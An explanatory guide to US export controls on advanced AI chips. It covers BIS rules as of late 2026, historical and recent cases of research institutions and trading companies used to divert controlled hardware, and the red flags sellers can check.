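# Front research institutions and restricted computing hardware: how to tell a real laboratory from a cover for diversion

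## What is controlled, and what counts as a front

A front research institution is an organisation that presents itself as a laboratory, an institute or a university department to hide who will end up with the goods it orders. Buyers have long used fronts to obtain weapons components and machine tools. Fronts matter for artificial intelligence because the United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, and some buyers it shuts out look for someone else to place the order. Export officials call the result diversion, meaning that controlled goods go to a place, a user or a use other than the one the buyer declared or the government permitted.

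The person best placed to stop a diversion is often an employee of a chip maker, server company or data centre, rather than an official. That employee must decide from an order form and a website whether an institute is genuine. Very often it is, even if it has six staff and a bad website. Judging such an order requires some knowledge of the law and some care with the word "front", which people use for at least five different arrangements.

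### Which goods, and for whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American controls on commercial exports. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the controls exist because the chips can be used for military intelligence and for designing weapons of mass destruction, and because China uses systems containing them to modernise its armed forces.

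The main measure for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running large AI models, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area. Servers that contain controlled chips are also controlled. "Restricted compute" here means the chips, the servers, and access to them over a network where the rules cover it.

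US export rules also apply abroad. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, but the chip depends on US technology, so it stays subject to those rules wherever it goes. A dealer in Dubai who sells one to a buyer in a third country is making a "reexport" and may need a US licence, just as a seller in California would.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends partly on the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them (with Hong Kong), and BIS treats Macau in the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4, which rest on national security and missile concerns, take in much of Central Asia and the Middle East. Restricted compute needs a licence for all of these, apart from a few countries that also belong to groups of close partners. On 19 November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where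 it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. The rule that did so, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), spares companies with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the seller reports the transactions. (Anyone who looks the rule up should know that it has "SI", for "Super Intelligence", wherever earlier rules have "AI". An executive order changed the term.)

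The controls also depend on who the user is, wherever it is located. A German subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese for this purpose, so a seller needs a licence to ship it an H200. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence, which it often refuses, and an Unverified List of organisations it could not confirm as genuine end users. Finally, forbidden uses, chiefly weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, can create a licence requirement for goods that would not otherwise need one.

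### How the rules stand in December 2026

The rules have changed so often that a compliance manual from early 2025 is now unsafe to rely on. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the confusion that followed over which parts still applied. The rule of November 2026 removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

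Until January 2026 BIS reviewed applications to send chips of the H200's class to China itself under a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants should expect a refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The conditions are strict: shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the goods, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so the dealer in Dubai and the Shanghai company's German subsidiary still face the presumption of denial.

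This route mainly suits very large companies. BIS expected it to add about 100 licence applications a year. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a committee of the House of Representatives found that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Approval did not guarantee delivery. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November Beijing was restricting imports of the H200, some 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia's interim chief executive had told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not say why or for how long. In practice, a small Chinese institute that wants a few servers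 has little access to legal supply, which leaves plenty of room for illegal suppliers.

For years the controls did not cover access over a network. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent in a third country the same machines it could not buy. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule covers only part of this access. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H200s) to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts providing such access after the chips have arrived. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking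 comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster call some of its assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on listed organisations to their majority-owned affiliates, so that a company could not escape the Entity List by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. It suspended the rule in November 2025 for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027, a step that DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing. In December 2026, therefore, a subsidiary does not fall under the Entity List merely because its parent is on it. This matters less for AI chips, because the test of headquarters and ultimate parent already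 covers a subsidiary whose listed parent is Chinese. The suspension has more effect on less advanced goods, and where the listed parent is outside the embargoed countries. Either way, a listed owner is a good reason to ask questions.

### Who is who in a sale

Suppose a materials science institute in Kuala Lumpur wants two servers with eight H200s each. It buys them through a local computer dealer rather than directly from the manufacturer in California. The dealer places the order, a freight company at the port receives the crates, and the university's computing centre signs for and installs the servers. A group of chemists then runs simulations on them.

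The dealer is the purchaser, because it made the contract with the manufacturer. It is also a reseller, but that describes its business and is not a separate role on a licence application. A consignee is whoever receives the goods. The freight company is an intermediate consignee, because it only forwards them, and the computing centre is the ultimate consignee. The end user is the person or organisation that will use the goods, here the chemists' institute. In a simpler sale, one organisation can be the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user.

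Nothing in this arrangement is improper. It has needed a licence since 19 November, because the servers are going to Malaysia and the institute has no American parent. But four organisations are involved besides the manufacturer and the chemists, and the manufacturer may have dealt with only one of them. A diverter needs only one false name in the chain, and the most useful one to falsify is the end user's.

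### Why not looking is no defence

Several of these controls, including the new one on data centres, depend on what the seller knows. More generally, nobody may proceed with a transaction with "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does, to include both positive knowledge that something is the case or is substantially certain to happen and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". According to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, this wording in the export rules dates from 1996, and US anti-bribery law applies the same idea to companies whose agents pay bribes.

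The authorities may infer such an awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. For example, a sales manager might learn that an "institute" has given a parcel shop as its delivery address, and decide not to ask where the servers will run. She does not know that they are bound for Shenzhen, but a court or BIS can count her decision not to ask against her, because it suggests that she expected an answer that would lose her the sale. BIS uses the term "self-blind" for this, and forbids it in its guidance.

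Hughes Hubbard (2025), another law firm, pointed out that all three documents on AI chips that BIS published on 13 May 2025 rely on the phrase about high probability, and advised chip companies to expect enforcement on that basis. A high probability is more than a possibility, and the test concerns what the particular seller was aware of. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and dropping the words "high probability", but those words were still in force when Hughes Hubbard wrote. A seller who asks sensible questions, gets consistent answers and is deceived by a good forgery does not have knowledge in this sense.

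BIS can still impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed shipment to a destination that requires a licence, whatever the exporter believed. The exporter's knowledge determines whether some of the controls apply, and it strongly affects how severely the government treats a violation.

In daily work, sellers apply the standard by looking for red flags, which are circumstances that oblige them to ask further questions before proceeding. The parcel shop is a red flag, but it proves nothing by itself, since a new laboratory may have no loading dock. A truthful answer can resolve the concern.

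### Five arrangements that share a name

Strictly speaking, a front exists to hide who will end up with the goods. People also use the word much more loosely, for arrangements that need different checks and in some cases are no cause for alarm.

The crudest kind of front is an invented laboratory, which has a name, a web page and perhaps a director but does no research. It may well appear in a company register, in which case it is also a shell, a registered entity with little or no staff, premises or activity. Many shells are lawful, including holding companies and spin-offs that have not yet hired anybody. A registration number is only a small part of the evidence needed to show that a laboratory exists.

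An alias easily passes a check for genuine research activity, because the staff, buildings and research are real but belong to an institution better known by another name. Universities often acquire extra names innocently, through translation, mergers, abbreviations and professors setting up their own centres. An alias becomes dangerous when the better-known name is on the Entity List. For example, the American software company Cadence supplied a listed Chinese military university under the name Central South CAD Center. An alias is not strictly a front, because there is no second organisation behind the name. The screener has to find out whether the buyer is who it says it is, and evidence of active laboratories doesn't help with that and may give false reassurance.

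A real institution that orders for a hidden user passes both of those checks. The university exists, uses its own name, and employs the professor who signed the form. But the machines are meant for somebody else, perhaps a company that pays for the professor's research, and the university's purchasing office may not know. For this one order, a genuine institution is acting as a front. What matters is who will use the goods, and identity documents cannot show that. The order itself may reveal more, if it is far too large for the group that placed it or includes equipment the group has no use for.

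Trading companies, by contrast, often look more suspicious than they are. The dealer in Kuala Lumpur is a small import firm with three employees and no conceivable need of its own for sixteen H200s, which will alarm a screener who mistakes it for the end user. Universities buy through dealers because tender rules push them to, or because the manufacturer does not sell directly to small customers. A trading company that openly names its customer is acting as an ordinary intermediary. It becomes a front when the institute it names never ordered anything, or when it conceals a customer that could not have bought in its own name. Since the question is again who will use the goods, someone has to ask the institute rather than the trading company, using a telephone number that did not come from the dealer's paperwork.

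The hardest arrangement to catch is a real laboratory that later passes on its machines or access to them, because everything it declares at the time of sale may be true. If its grant runs out a year later, it might sell the servers to a nearby company or rent out time on them. BIS counts a change of end user or end use within one country as a transfer, which can need a licence just as an export does. The new rule on data centres is little help with a buyer of this size. Two servers with sixteen H200s come to about 250,000 TPP, roughly two per cent of the amount at which that rule begins to apply. No document from the time of the order can fully establish who will use the goods later, so a contract with conditions and another check after delivery are also needed.

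### Why a research label reassures

BIS's May 2025 guidance to chip sellers contains no warning sign specific to research institutions, so the appeal to a diverter of posing as one has to be inferred from how sellers and officials think. Three considerations seem to explain most of that appeal.

The controls exist because of weapons and military intelligence, but civilian research uses the same chips. A server delivered for climate modelling can run a weapons simulation without modification. A civilian-sounding purpose, such as modelling proteins or monsoons, is therefore only as credible as the evidence that the institute is doing that work.

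Academic habits also make irregularities look normal. Researchers hold two or three posts at once, write from private e-mail addresses, share machines with visitors and collaborate across borders with people they have met once at a conference. Any of this would start an inquiry at a bank, but it is common at universities, and sellers who have dealt with them learn to let it pass. Usually the sellers are right to, but a buyer with something to hide can use the same informality as cover. It also gets honest laboratories into trouble with sellers who are used to corporate customers.

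Laboratories also tend to place small orders, which get less scrutiny, a sensible way to use limited staff. The AI Diffusion Rule would have written this into law by letting a consignee receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year without an individual licence, provided that it had no headquarters or parent in an embargoed country or Macau. The White House said at the time that most chip orders would fall below the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

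The exemption never operated because the government never enforced the rule, but it shows how much hardware could count as "small". The limit was about 1,700 H200s a year, worth roughly $50 million at about $30,000 each. That is more than twice the 12 million TPP that BIS now treats as a significant amount when a data centre provides it to Chinese companies. The exemption was meant for buyers presumed harmless, while the BIS threshold is meant for users presumed risky, but the purpose of a front is to get risky users treated as harmless buyers. The allowance also applied to each consignee separately, so two institutes could have received twice as much as one, and it would have mattered whether they were really separate.

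## How research institutions have been used as cover: the public record

### A university that bought for the military

The fullest public account of a university acting as a front concerns Iran, about three decades before the United States restricted AI chips. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the Physics Research Center (PHRC), a military-linked institute in north Tehran, bought equipment abroad in the name of Sharif University of Technology. The evidence is about 1,600 telexes, the typed messages companies exchanged before e-mail. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that studies nuclear proliferation, analysed them some twenty years later.

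*The Physics Research Center Telexes*, by Albright and Brannan, describes how the university's purchasing department placed the first order, which gave the supplier an educational reason for the purchase. When payment was due, the PHRC and its head, Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi-Zavareh, appeared in the correspondence as the responsible party. In one telex the university gave Shahmoradi "full authority" over ordering, payment and delivery.

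In 1991 Ali Akbar Salehi, who then headed the university and later became foreign minister, signed an end-user guarantee for a European supplier, certifying that the goods had no military use and would serve for teaching, demonstrations or student research. The letter was about as good an assurance as a seller could get, because the university was real and its head had signed in person. The supplier then had trouble getting paid by the Frankfurt branch of Iran's Bank Sepah, and the branch sent its questions to the PHRC's telex number instead of the university's. Albright and Brannan conclude that the PHRC was probably the real purchaser.

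In *The Telexes*, Albright and Brannan (2012) trace the purchase of two whole body counters further than any other, from the first enquiry to the machines' final location. These counters measure the radioactivity inside a person. In late 1990 someone using Sharif University's telex number wrote to the Vienna agent of Canberra Industries, an American maker of radiation instruments. The messages carried reference numbers in the PHRC's format, of a kind that Albright and Brannan link to its radiation safety department. By April 1992 the replies were going to the PHRC's own telex number, although Canberra's side still addressed them to the university.

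The US Commerce Department twice told Canberra that it needed no individual licence to ship the counters to Sharif's health physics department. Officials already had doubts about the university when they gave the second reply, in January 1992. That month they refused to let Canberra send it a multi-channel analyser, which sorts radiation signals by energy, and called Sharif an "inappropriate recipient" of controlled American goods.

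Canberra's own technicians installed the machines at an unmarked site near the city of Karaj, about 45 minutes west of Tehran, rather than at the university. They found a few garages and some tractors there, and installed the counters in two truck trailers inside one of the garages. At least one counter was later at the PHRC's headquarters, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned of it in 2003. Iran demolished the buildings soon afterwards. Mobile counters have legitimate uses, such as emergency response, but the declared user was a university department on a Tehran street. The technicians were better placed than any licensing officer to notice that something was wrong.

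Iran, however, told the IAEA that its civilian atomic energy organisation had bought the counters for a medical and agricultural research centre at Karaj. It also maintained that purchases listing the PHRC were really for Sharif, the reverse of the accusation. Another objection, published on ZNetwork, is that the goods in the telexes were all dual-use and could have served non-nuclear purposes. No court has tested any of this, the set of telexes is incomplete, and Albright and Brannan write "likely" at several important steps in their argument.

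The dual-use objection concerns what the equipment was for. A seller first needs to know who will have it, and the evidence on that is much stronger, because the telex numbers, the payments and the installation site all point to someone other than the university. Senior IAEA officials also told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the agency had known for many years of Sharif's central role in illicit nuclear procurement.

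The PHRC also bought under names other than Sharif's. It probably ordered an American minicomputer through Amir Kabir University, another institution in Tehran, and it bought other goods under the name of Kala Naft, a procurement company for the oil and gas industry. Britain and Japan sanctioned Kala Naft about ten years later. The British government named the PHRC itself in February 1998, according to Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*, which gives the centre's address as a post office box at Sharif University. Official warnings would therefore have been of little help to a European supplier in 1991. Press reports came sooner. Journalists wrote in 1993 that the university was buying for a secret enrichment programme, and Sharif's name appeared less often in the PHRC's purchases after that.

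One attempt failed because Sharif indicated to a supplier that the parts were for nuclear research and uranium enrichment, and the supplier declined to quote a price.

### Chinese universities that buy in their own names

Investigators of AI chip diversion have mostly worked from Chinese procurement records, and most of the buyers they have found there are not fronts. Public institutions in China publish notices of what they want to buy and who has won the contract. A university on the Entity List that posts such a notice on its own website is not hiding its identity. If somebody lied to get the chips, it was probably someone further up the supply chain, between the manufacturer and the local reseller. The records are still useful to a screener because they show who wants restricted hardware, how much they want, and what sort of company supplies it.

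C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public documents, did the largest such review for a *New York Times* investigation in August 2024. It searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for references to restricted chips and servers that would contain them, and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers that had acquired such chips after the October 2022 controls. Some were on the Entity List, and others were large universities or laboratories.

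A second study, C4ADS (2026), found that Chinese universities and research institutions procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts, and the sellers were often regional dealers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS counted only chips the documents mention explicitly, and considers the total almost certainly too low.

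C4ADS's summary of the findings, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, makes the stronger claim that the universities used their academic status to justify imports and obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies. The four examples in the summary don't establish this. One is a medical AI platform at Peking University, where the listed items are a network switch, storage and a Huawei server. Another is a facial recognition server for "smart classrooms", with no chip named. A third is a tender, not yet awarded, for two Nvidia A800s and ten gaming cards. Only the fourth both reached the award stage and names a restricted AI chip. In it, a state-owned telecommunications institute ordered four Nvidia A100s under its own name for a communications platform. The count of 56 must rest mainly on other contracts, which C4ADS keeps on file and offers on request. Bundling also has an innocent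 explanation, since a hospital that wants an AI platform needs switches and storage as well as processors.

The most detailed recent findings come from a Reuters report, *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), based on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. The main buyer was Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October its management school bought two H200s from a local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, for a total of 874,700 yuan. The chips cost about $61,500 each, roughly double the usual price. A premium this large is consistent with smuggling, though scarcity and a dealer's margin could also explain some of it.

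The same university rents far more than it buys. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, at about 441,000 yuan each, for access to eight-H200 servers. If each contract covered one server, the school got eight chips for seven months for about the price the management school later paid for one. That would be about 11 yuan per chip per hour, close to the 10 yuan in a notice for the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, which was renting H800s. Another institute at Northwestern Polytechnical paid 375,000 yuan to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations on at least 24 A100s. The notices contain little about where these servers are. A research group that needs results more than equipment has little reason to set up a front.

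CNN counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, two of them within the previous few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) reports, based on 54 procurement records, that Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090 gaming cards between November 2025 and May 2026. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, also mapped the suppliers' owners and managers, and found that the suppliers included both established AI firms and newly formed companies.

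Adding these counts together would be a mistake because the investigations overlap. Beihang University in Beijing, for example, appears in several of them because they rely on the same kind of public notice and focus on the same military-linked buyers.

An authorised dealer's involvement does not rule out diversion either. The Wire China, a business magazine, compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked organisations, most of them on the Entity List. Nvidia replied that any company may join its partner network and that members do not necessarily receive products. One partner, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military contracts had included Nvidia goods.

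### What a tender proves

Readers tend to infer more from a procurement notice than it shows. A tender shows that an institution wanted a product and was prepared to say so publicly. Sometimes it shows less, because the buyer asks for chips that match Nvidia's specifications, and another maker's product might meet them. The OECD's *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, reports only that several defence-linked universities had sought to buy or rent chips such as the H200, which is evidence of demand.

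An award notice adds the winning supplier's name and usually a price. Baptista points out that Chinese law requires procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil the order before announcing the winner, which makes delivery more likely. The notice is still not a record of delivery, as The Wire China says in describing its method. Confirming that the chips arrived would require an acceptance certificate, a serial number or a photograph of the machine.

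Even proof of delivery would not show when the chips entered China. The A100 went on sale in 2020, and Nvidia could sell it there freely until October 2022. The A800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, stayed legal for about a year longer. A university that buys four A100s in 2026 may therefore be getting old stock, perhaps second-hand. An H200 cannot be stock from before the controls, because Nvidia announced that chip after they began. But the US government has licensed some H200 exports since January 2026, so an H200 in Xi'an could have entered China lawfully for a different customer. That customer's licence would not have allowed the chip to be passed to a university on the Entity List.

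It is equally hard to tell from a notice whether the seller acted legally. According to The Wire China, Chinese companies can lawfully supply Entity List universities with some Nvidia products if the goods come from outside the United States, fall below the performance limits and contain few controlled American inputs. Analysts at Georgetown University estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China.

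The notices are weakest as evidence of what the manufacturer knew. In March 2026 Reuters reported that four Chinese universities had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (2026) names two of them. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang bought a workstation with four in March 2026. Tom's Hardware writes that the universities bought from Super Micro, but that it is unclear how. Baptista's later summary is more careful and says the servers came through domestic resellers. A server's brand identifies its manufacturer, but the server may have had several owners since it was built.

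### Trading companies in the American cases

American prosecutors can describe concealment in more detail because they have bank transfers, shipping papers and private messages. The goods in their cases also far exceed the purchases in the Chinese notices. In each of four prosecutions from 2025 and 2026, the cover was a commercial company, and only one has so far produced a conviction on the public record.

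In a Florida case, the alleged cover was a real estate company. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) summarises an indictment alleging that two of the four defendants owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. They allegedly used it to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, with false papers and invented contracts, and received more than $3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes the US attorney asking, "What in heaven's name, is a realty company from Tampa doing" with such exports. Any supplier could have asked the same question before shipping, but prosecutors say the man who supplied these chips, through his electronics company in Alabama,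 was part of the conspiracy, in which case the cover did not have to convince him.

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Texas in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and their recipients, and more than $50 million came from China to fund the purchases.

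The Wire China reports that prosecutors charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. The complaint against Gong alleges that his associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN".

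In the third case, the alleged fronts had to get past people who did check. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English used the names of Thai companies to order servers from a manufacturer in California. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, and signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. The buyers paid over $20 million in January 2024.

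The order fell through after English, with a compliance review approaching, asked the server manufacturer to add Zheng and Kelly to the correspondence. The manufacturer replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among the recipients. The chipmaker then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. The server manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded the payment, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. In April 2024 English allegedly tried again in the name of a second Thai company, but that order also failed. In a draft message, Kelly sought a "pass through partner" for customers in China, which suggests that the group thought it could recruit a front when needed.

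Earthmade Computer, the newest case, was an established kind of business with an obvious reason to buy servers. Federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get the servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). For a screener, the most useful detail is that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024, according to the indictment (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). A freight company has no use for AI servers itself, so when one pays for them, somebody should ask whose money it is. The same question would have been worth asking about the PHRC's payments in Frankfurt.

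| Case | Cover | Goods | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Property company with no property business | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s stopped | Indictment, November 2025; allegations |
| Hao Global | Small Texas company, with false recipients on the shipping papers | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan deny the charges |
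| Zheng, Kelly and English | Thai companies named as buyers | 750 servers for about $170 million, then 500 more; neither order completed | Criminal complaints, March 2026; allegations |
| Earthmade Computer | Working server dealer, with false end users | More than $300 million of servers | Indictment, September 2026; allegations |

Other prosecutions follow the same pattern. Prosecutors say that two people in California used a company called ALX Solutions to ship controlled chips to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Tom's Hardware notes that the company was founded shortly after the licence requirement came in. In the Super Micro smuggling case, the Justice Department alleges that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the end user of about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

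The buyers in these cases probably didn't pose as laboratories because their orders were so large. A new cloud company might plausibly want 750 servers, but a chemistry institute would not, so claiming to be one would draw attention. Posing as a research institution suits a buyer who wants only a few machines or is patient enough to split a large order. A seller who mostly handles large commercial orders will therefore learn little about research fronts from the famous cases, and a university sales team should not take much comfort from the absence of such fronts in those cases.

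### Has anyone invented an institute?

No wholly invented research institute appears as a buyer of AI chips in any of these prosecutions or procurement investigations. The nearest examples all differ in an important way. The PHRC used the name of a university with real students and a health physics department. Central South CAD Center, Cadence's customer, was an alias. "SANDKYAN" was allegedly only a name on a label, and the Thai companies in the Zheng case claimed to be commercial buyers.

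An invented institute may still have bought chips, but there are reasons to think this is an unattractive way to buy them. An invented laboratory needs researchers, publications and some history, which a suspicious seller can look for, while a trading company needs only a registration and a bank account, and nobody expects it to have published anything. A diverter who wants an academic name may find it easier to use a real institution's name with help from someone inside, as the PHRC did. Buyers in China can apparently get small numbers of restricted chips from a local dealer without disguising themselves.

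On the evidence so far, a real institution ordering for someone else is a better documented danger than an invented one. A screener should still confirm that an unfamiliar institute exists, because the check takes little effort and an invented institute should fail it.

### Only the failures surface

All of these cases became public because something went wrong for the people involved or because a law required them to publish, which limits what a seller can learn from them. The Chinese notices cover public institutions, so a private laboratory, or a company that buys through one, does not appear in them. The Wire China also found purchasers in the official data whose names the authorities had concealed, which generally indicates a sensitive state organisation. Investigators look for universities with military ties, so those are the ones they report.

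Prosecutions can come years after the shipments. A white-collar defence lawyer told Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, that most export investigations take years, so current ones may not produce charges for several more. Earthmade's alleged shipments date from 2023 and 2024, and the indictment came in September 2026. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way for chips to prove their location, notes that investigators in the recent American cases had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. If someone set up a false institute in 2025 and it worked, we should not expect a court record of it yet.

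The people who get caught may also be the careless ones. English allegedly put his Chinese partner's address in an e-mail to the compliance staff he was trying to deceive. Kelly and Zheng discussed their customers in writing. A better organised group with a willing professor and a plausibly sized order might have left no such traces, and warning signs drawn from the known cases might not identify it.

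The public record also lacks data on legitimate buyers. The cases show how often certain features occur among fronts that investigators have caught, but a seller needs to know what share of buyers with those features are fronts, and nobody publishes that figure. For example, WireScreen found newly formed companies among Tsinghua's suppliers, but around a third of Nvidia's listed partners in China are less than ten years old, according to The Wire China, so a company's age alone does little to distinguish fronts from legitimate buyers. There is also no public count of small institutes that used their servers as they had said they would, but waited months for them because their website looked suspicious.

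## Checking that the institution exists and who owns it

A screener can do most of this stage at a desk, before the sales team has promised the buyer a delivery date. The screener starts with the buyer's exact legal name and ends by searching the government's lists. The order matters because each search uses names found in earlier steps, and someone who searches the Entity List for a bad translation of a name will find nothing.

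### What BIS asks sellers to check

The guidance that BIS published on 13 May 2025 is the nearest thing sellers of AI chips have to an official checklist. It contains eleven red flags, and seven actions to take with new customers and with companies that rent out computing power. BIS gives them as two numbered lists. Sorted by the question each one helps to answer, they look like this (the red flag on unknown locations covers two questions, so it appears twice):

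| Question | Red flags | Actions for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: does the buyer exist, and who owns it? | Little or no online presence, or suspicious differences between language versions of the website; unknown headquarters or ultimate parent; an address shared with a listed party, or similar to one; an end user at a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Check the date of incorporation, for example whether it falls after October 2022; trace ownership to any headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country |
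| Activity: would it use such chips? | A consignee whose business has no need of many AI chips, such as a freight forwarder or mail centre | Check that the end user, the end use and the line of business fit the goods |
| Order: does the purchase make sense? | No advanced chips before October 2022; a sharp rise in purchases since then; a purchaser in a country where the chips need a licence | Tell the customer which destinations need a licence |
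| Site: where will the machines run? | Unknown delivery or installation address; a home address, no other location, and more chips than one person would use; a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling or space | Get a written statement from the data centre, and preferably visit or send an auditor; look harder at sites of 10 megawatts or more |
| Final user: who will use the computing power? | A cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | Get a signed certificate naming all the parties and the intended use |

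BIS does not weight these signs or set a pass mark. Some of them overlap. For example, an institute founded in 2024 was incorporated recently and cannot have bought chips before October 2022, so a seller who counts both signs counts its age twice.

The BIS guidance ends with a list of facts to collect, which would be a good basis for a first letter to the buyer. The list covers the buyer's full name, address, website, line of business and role in the sale, where the machines will run, and where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. New customers should also send a copy of their business licence. BIS suggests looking for mismatches in the answers, such as a telephone number from the wrong country, and regards unwillingness to sign as a possible red flag. It does not specify which public records sellers should compare the answers with.

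### Name and registration

The check starts with the buyer's legal name, in its own language and script, copied from the business licence or founding document. The English name on an order form may have no official standing. A Chinese company, for example, registers its name in Chinese characters and can adopt or change an English one without telling the registry.

A Chinese company's English and Chinese names can differ widely, as two companies that the *New York Times* investigated in 2026 show. English-language reports call them New Matrix and Maginfra. A report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, *美准中企經手輝達晶片 紐時揭兩公司辦公室空蕩、背景關係可疑*, calls them 新矩陣 and, apparently for Maginfra, 至索. The first is a literal translation of "New Matrix". The second is pronounced "Zhisuo", which sounds nothing like "Maginfra", so software that matches names by spelling or sound would not connect them. Taiwan also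 writes 陣 where mainland China writes 阵, and a search that doesn't account for the difference can miss the company. These are also not full legal names, which in China normally include a place, a line of business and a legal form. A screener should therefore take the characters from the licence, not from a news story or a translation program.

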